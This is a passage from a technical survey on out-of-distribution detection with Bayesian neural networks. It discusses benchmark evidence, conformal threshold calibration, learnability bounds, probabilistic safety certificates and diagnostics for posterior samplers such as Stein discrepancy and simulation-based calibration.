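They apply the same construction to the network's hidden layers to cover those too. The added variance then grows with how unusual an image's features are, even if its pixel values are ordinary. They measured the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets. For digits, the extension reduced it from 24.8% to 3.9%. For photographs in ten classes, it hardly changed, going from 29.8% to 29.6%, although tuning on noise images reduced it to 24.2%. With a hundred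 classes, the tuned version still had a rate of 63.0%, so a proof about the limit doesn't rule out many errors at realistic distances.

### Benchmarks that favour Bayesian methods

Some benchmarks favour Bayesian methods on unfamiliar images that have not been scaled up. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) compared several of these methods with a single network on twelve pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during training, improved AUROC by an average of 6.6% relative to the single network, and Monte Carlo dropout improved it by 2.8%. For networks trained on ten classes of photographs and tested on house numbers, SWAG raised AUROC from 89.7% to 98.6%.

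Gains of this size matter to anyone choosing a detector. They are weak evidence for premise 4, because neither method samples the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues point out that SWAG and dropout stay close to the MAP solution, which protects them from the random weights that harmed the HMC networks. An approximation may therefore work well because it differs from the posterior. (Inputs that someone has deliberately chosen to mislead a network can also receive low uncertainty.)

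The best Bayesian scores also don't always have to measure how much the networks disagree. In Raina and Schmah's experiments with 5,000 photographs, mutual information, which does measure disagreement, had an average AUROC of about 69% over four unfamiliar datasets. A score that averages the networks' logits and takes the largest one doesn't measure disagreement, but it reached about 93%. Much of the benefit may come from the better logits that averaging gives rather than from epistemic uncertainty.

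Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, criticize the habit of testing new approximate inference methods on OOD benchmarks when introducing them, because this gives the impression that the true posterior is a good detector. Such comparisons usually keep the architecture and prior fixed and change only the approximation. D'Angelo and Henning's experiments instead kept inference exact and changed the kernel, which drastically changed the uncertainty away from the data.

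## Tests and guarantees that address the flag directly

The four-premise argument derives the flag's error rates from the accuracy of the posterior. A developer can instead bound the finished detector's errors directly. Bounding false alarms requires few assumptions, but bounding misses requires strong assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs.

### Calibrating the threshold on familiar inputs

Conformal calibration sets the threshold by ranking. The developer sets aside n familiar inputs x₁, …, xₙ that played no part in training, computes their scores, and gives each new input x the p-value

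p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The flag fires if p(x) ≤ δ. With n = 999 and δ = 0.05, it fires when at most 49 held-out inputs score at least as high as x, which puts x among the top 50 of 1,000. A familiar x is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, and ties can only lower it. The proof holds for any score fixed before calibration, so a score computed from three networks from a chain that never converged has the same guarantee as one computed from exact posterior samples.

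The held-out inputs and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Calibrating on training images breaks this assumption because networks tend to be more confident on images they have been fitted to, so the flag fires too often on new ones. Switching to a new scanner can also break it. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions to such shifts. The usual extensions reweight the calibration inputs, which requires estimating how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

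The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates only once. For continuous scores, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)δ rounded down. In the example this is Beta(50, 950), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about 8% give a rate above 6%.

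*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses this distribution to find a stricter cut-off. For n = 999, flagging only the top 41 ranks instead of the top 50 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. A developer who wants to choose δ after looking at the scores needs a guarantee that holds for every δ at once. Bates and colleagues provide this guarantee by raising the p-values, for example from 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration inputs.

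Even a 5% false-alarm rate can leave people checking mostly false warnings. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the flag catches them all, it also flags about 495 familiar ones, so 83% of its warnings are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, still keeps the expected share of false warnings below a chosen level when used with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. Fisher's method, which combines a batch's p-values into one test, needs a correction because the p-values all depend on the same calibration inputs. Without it, the method's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5% for large batches three times the size of the calibration set.

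A calibration set can also be too small for a test to flag anything. With ten calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, so a test at the 5% level never flags an input. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) calibrates each class separately and finds that detection collapses on two datasets with about 1,300 to 1,400 training images each, suggesting coarse p-values as the likely reason. The same method did well on coloured digits, with about 600 calibration images per class.

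None of this limits the miss rate. If the score is a random number, conformal calibration still gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the detector misses 95% of out-of-distribution inputs. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing detection, points out that calibration does not improve the ordering of the scores. It therefore can't make up for a low AUROC.

### When a bound on misses is possible

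Unless a flag marks every input, the unfamiliar inputs could all be ones it leaves unmarked, and its miss rate would then be 100%. A bound on the miss rate therefore has to restrict where unfamiliar inputs can come from.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out which restrictions are enough to make detection learnable. An algorithm trains only on familiar data and picks a detector from a given class of rules. They call detection learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest the class allows as the training set grows, at a single rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that if all pairs are allowed, no algorithm can achieve this for any class of rules that offers a real choice between flagging and accepting.

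Overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough to cause the failure. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones are uniform between 0 and 2. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule is to accept everything below 1 and flag the rest, which errs 25% of the time. If 90% are unfamiliar, that rule errs 45% of the time, and the best rule is to flag everything, which errs 10% of the time. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to choose the better rule.

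Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks of a fixed size, detection is learnable even without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They prove similar impossibility results for AUROC. The number of digital images of a given size is finite, but 784 pixels with 256 grey levels allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. The simplest learner flags every image outside the training set, and its false-alarm rate would stay close to 100% for any realistic amount of data.

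A more useful condition applies when there are finitely many candidates for the familiar distribution. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single rule comes close to both the lowest miss rate and the lowest false-alarm rate for every unfamiliar distribution that could be paired with it. Fang and colleagues expect this condition to hold for images whose content and style differ clearly from those of the training set, but it is less plausible for an unfamiliar breed of dog.

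*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) allows any detection rule and relaxes the definition of learnability, so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the unknown distributions. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable. For example, 1,000 training inputs scattered between 0 and 1 could be draws from the whole interval, or from a fixed list of ten billion numbers with all the unfamiliar inputs in the gaps. No detector works in both cases, because inputs in the gaps should be accepted in the first and flagged in the second. A larger training set would eventually reveal this list through repeated numbers, but a longer list would create the same problem for that training set.

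They then add assumptions that make detection possible.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the amount of data be bounded in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
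| No overlap, familiar inputs spread continuously over a convex region | Yes | No |

With a gap of τ, the detector accepts every input within τ of some training input and flags the rest. It never misses an out-of-distribution input, and its false alarms become rarer as training inputs fill the familiar region. Filling that region can take a prohibitive amount of data in many dimensions. Covering a unit square with cells at most 0.1 across takes 225 cells, and each cell where familiar inputs often fall needs a training input. Covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes about 10¹⁵ cells. Real data may occupy a much smaller region, but that would have to be shown.

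This detector measures distance, and disagreement between networks is a substitute only if it is reliably high far from the data. For the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel from the previous section, this can be proved. With n training inputs, length scale l and noise variance s², the exact posterior variance at any input more than τ from all of them is at least

1 − n·exp(−τ²/l²)/s².

With 1,000 training inputs, s² = 0.02 and τ = 5l, the variance is above 0.999999 of its prior value. A threshold on this score therefore flags every input beyond that distance. No such bound holds for the ReLU kernel, whose posterior variance was zero at the origin. The RBF guarantee also helps little with images, where pixel distance is a poor measure of how closely an input resembles the training data.

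A data stream can be monitored without judging each input separately, but the guarantees still require the unfamiliar distribution to differ enough from the familiar one. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over time. Raising its alarm threshold increases the mean time to a false alarm exponentially, but increases the detection delay only linearly.

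*OT-DETECT* (2026), on attacks against industrial control systems, also bounds the chance of a miss. To detect a change with probability at least 1 − ε, its detector needs a window of

(θh + log(1/ε))/c

observations, where h is the threshold, θ a positive constant, and c a constant that is small when the change is slight. With θh = 10 and ε = 0.01, the window is 30 observations for c = 0.5 and 293 for c = 0.05. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the window. This can work for a camera that enters fog and stays there, but not for a single unfamiliar scan.

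### Certificates for a given distribution over weights

If the developer can name the inputs of concern, it is possible to prove how the network behaves on all inputs near them. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, choose a region T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs, and define

P_safe(T, S) = the probability that a network drawn from the distribution over weights maps every input in T into S.

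To bound P_safe from below, the algorithm draws a weight vector and puts a box around it. It passes the box of weights and the region of inputs through the network together, tracking the smallest and largest value each unit can take. If all possible outputs lie in S, every network in the box is safe. The total probability of the safe boxes, with overlaps counted once, is a lower bound on P_safe.

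One example is the two-weight ReLU network w₂·max(0, w₁x), with inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 and acceptable outputs between 0.5 and 1.5. If both weights are between 0.85 and 1.15, the output lies between 0.65 and 1.46, so this box of weights is safe. If the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the box has a probability of 0.75, so P_safe, the probability that the weights are safe, is at least 0.75. Widening the box to weights between 0.8 and 1.2 allows an output of 1.58, so it fails the check.

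In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to uncertainty. For each class, they find the highest probability it can receive in each weight box, average these values over the boxes, and assume a probability of 1 for weights that no box covers. If the result is below a chosen confidence for every class, the averaged prediction is provably uncertain throughout the region. For a digit classifier shown pictures of clothing, they certified on average that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel could push the confidence above 40%, but they could guarantee nothing for changes of up to 0.10.

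On a two-class traffic-sign task, the method certified uncertainty around 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. These certificates bound misses for the chosen images and their close neighbours, but the network was only 72% accurate on ordinary test images. Without the training that made certification possible, accuracy was 98%, but the method could not certify any image. The bounds also get looser as networks get wider, so the method does not yet extend to large classifiers.

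The probability in these certificates is taken over whatever weight distribution the algorithm is given, which in the 2020 experiments was a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. P_safe is the probability of an event, so if the approximation is within total variation distance δ of the posterior, the two values of P_safe differ by at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a certified P_safe of 0.97 guarantees at least 0.92 under the posterior. If δ is unknown, the certificate gives no guarantee under the posterior.

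The earlier network b(ax + z) shows how large the error can be. Near the unfamiliar input x = 1, z = 1, one of its two modes predicts about 1.85 and the other about −0.05. Suppose an output above 1 counts as safe. If the samples are confined to the first mode, the certificate correctly reports that P_safe is close to 1 for those samples, but under the exact posterior P_safe is about one half.

For a flag in use, this limitation matters less than it may seem. When Wicker and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, they shrink each box to a single sampled network, so the certificate applies to exactly the networks that the system runs and requires none of the four premises.

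### Testing the sampler's output

Other checks keep the original argument and test one of its links. The kernel Stein discrepancy tests premise 1 by comparing the samples with the posterior's gradient. Under the exact posterior, any smooth function g that does not grow too fast satisfies

E[∇·g(θ) − g(θ)·∇U(θ)] = 0,

where ∇·g is the sum of the derivatives of g's components, each with respect to its own weight. The normalising constant does not appear. For a one-dimensional Gaussian target with variance 1 and g(θ) = θ, the bracket is 1 − θ². ULA's samples at h = 0.1 have variance 1.053 and give an average of −0.053. SGLD samples that overstate the variance 6.3 times, as in the earlier minibatch example, give −5.3. R-hat would be close to 1 for converged chains in both cases, because all the chains share the same bias.

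The discrepancy is the largest such average over a family of functions g defined by a kernel. It has a closed formula that sums over all pairs of samples, so 1,000 samples require a million terms. Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, show that with the common Gaussian kernel in three or more dimensions, the discrepancy can go to zero even when the samples do not approach the target. They prove that a kernel with slower decay, (c² + ‖θ − θ′‖²)^(−1/2), avoids this problem if the gradient of U is Lipschitz and pulls distant points together. Logistic regression with a Gaussian prior meets these conditions, but deep networks generally don't. *HyperMC* (2026) uses this discrepancy to tune stochastic gradient samplers.

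Missing modes are hard to detect with a Stein discrepancy. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) shows that the relative Fisher information, which was small for a chain stuck in one well, is a Stein discrepancy. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) describes how other methods based on gradients of the log density are also insensitive to the proportions of well-separated modes. Gorham and Mackey's theorem covers some mixtures of Gaussians, but it concerns the limit in which the discrepancy goes to zero. For a finite set of samples from one mode, the discrepancy can be too small to distinguish from random error.

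Simulation-based calibration can detect a missing mode, because it uses simulated data for which the true weights are known. It has four steps:

1. Draw weights from the prior.
2. Use that network to generate labels for the training inputs.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data.
4. Record where the true value of some quantity ranks among its sampled values.

If the posterior samples are exact and independent, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the ranks should be uniform over many repetitions. If the samples were 2.5 times too spread out, as in the minibatch example, the true value would fall near the middle too often, and nominal 90% intervals would contain it more than 99.9% of the time.

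The quantity can be the prediction at an unfamiliar input, so the procedure can test premises 1 and 2 together where the flag depends on them. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that earlier versions of the procedure could never detect a sampler that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true weights and the samples then come from the same distribution and the ranks are uniform. They recommend adding the likelihood of the data as a test quantity, because the true weights tend to fit the data better than random draws from the prior.

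The check takes too much computation for large networks. Repeating Izmailov and colleagues' reference run 200 times would take about 12 billion passes through the data. The posteriors for the simulated datasets may also be easier to sample than the posterior for the real one. In the two-weight example with a prior precision of 10, the product ab has an absolute value of at least 1 in only about one of 90,000 draws from the prior. A few hundred simulations would almost certainly include no dataset whose posterior modes are as well separated as those for labels that average 1, so a sampler could pass the check and still miss half of the actual posterior.
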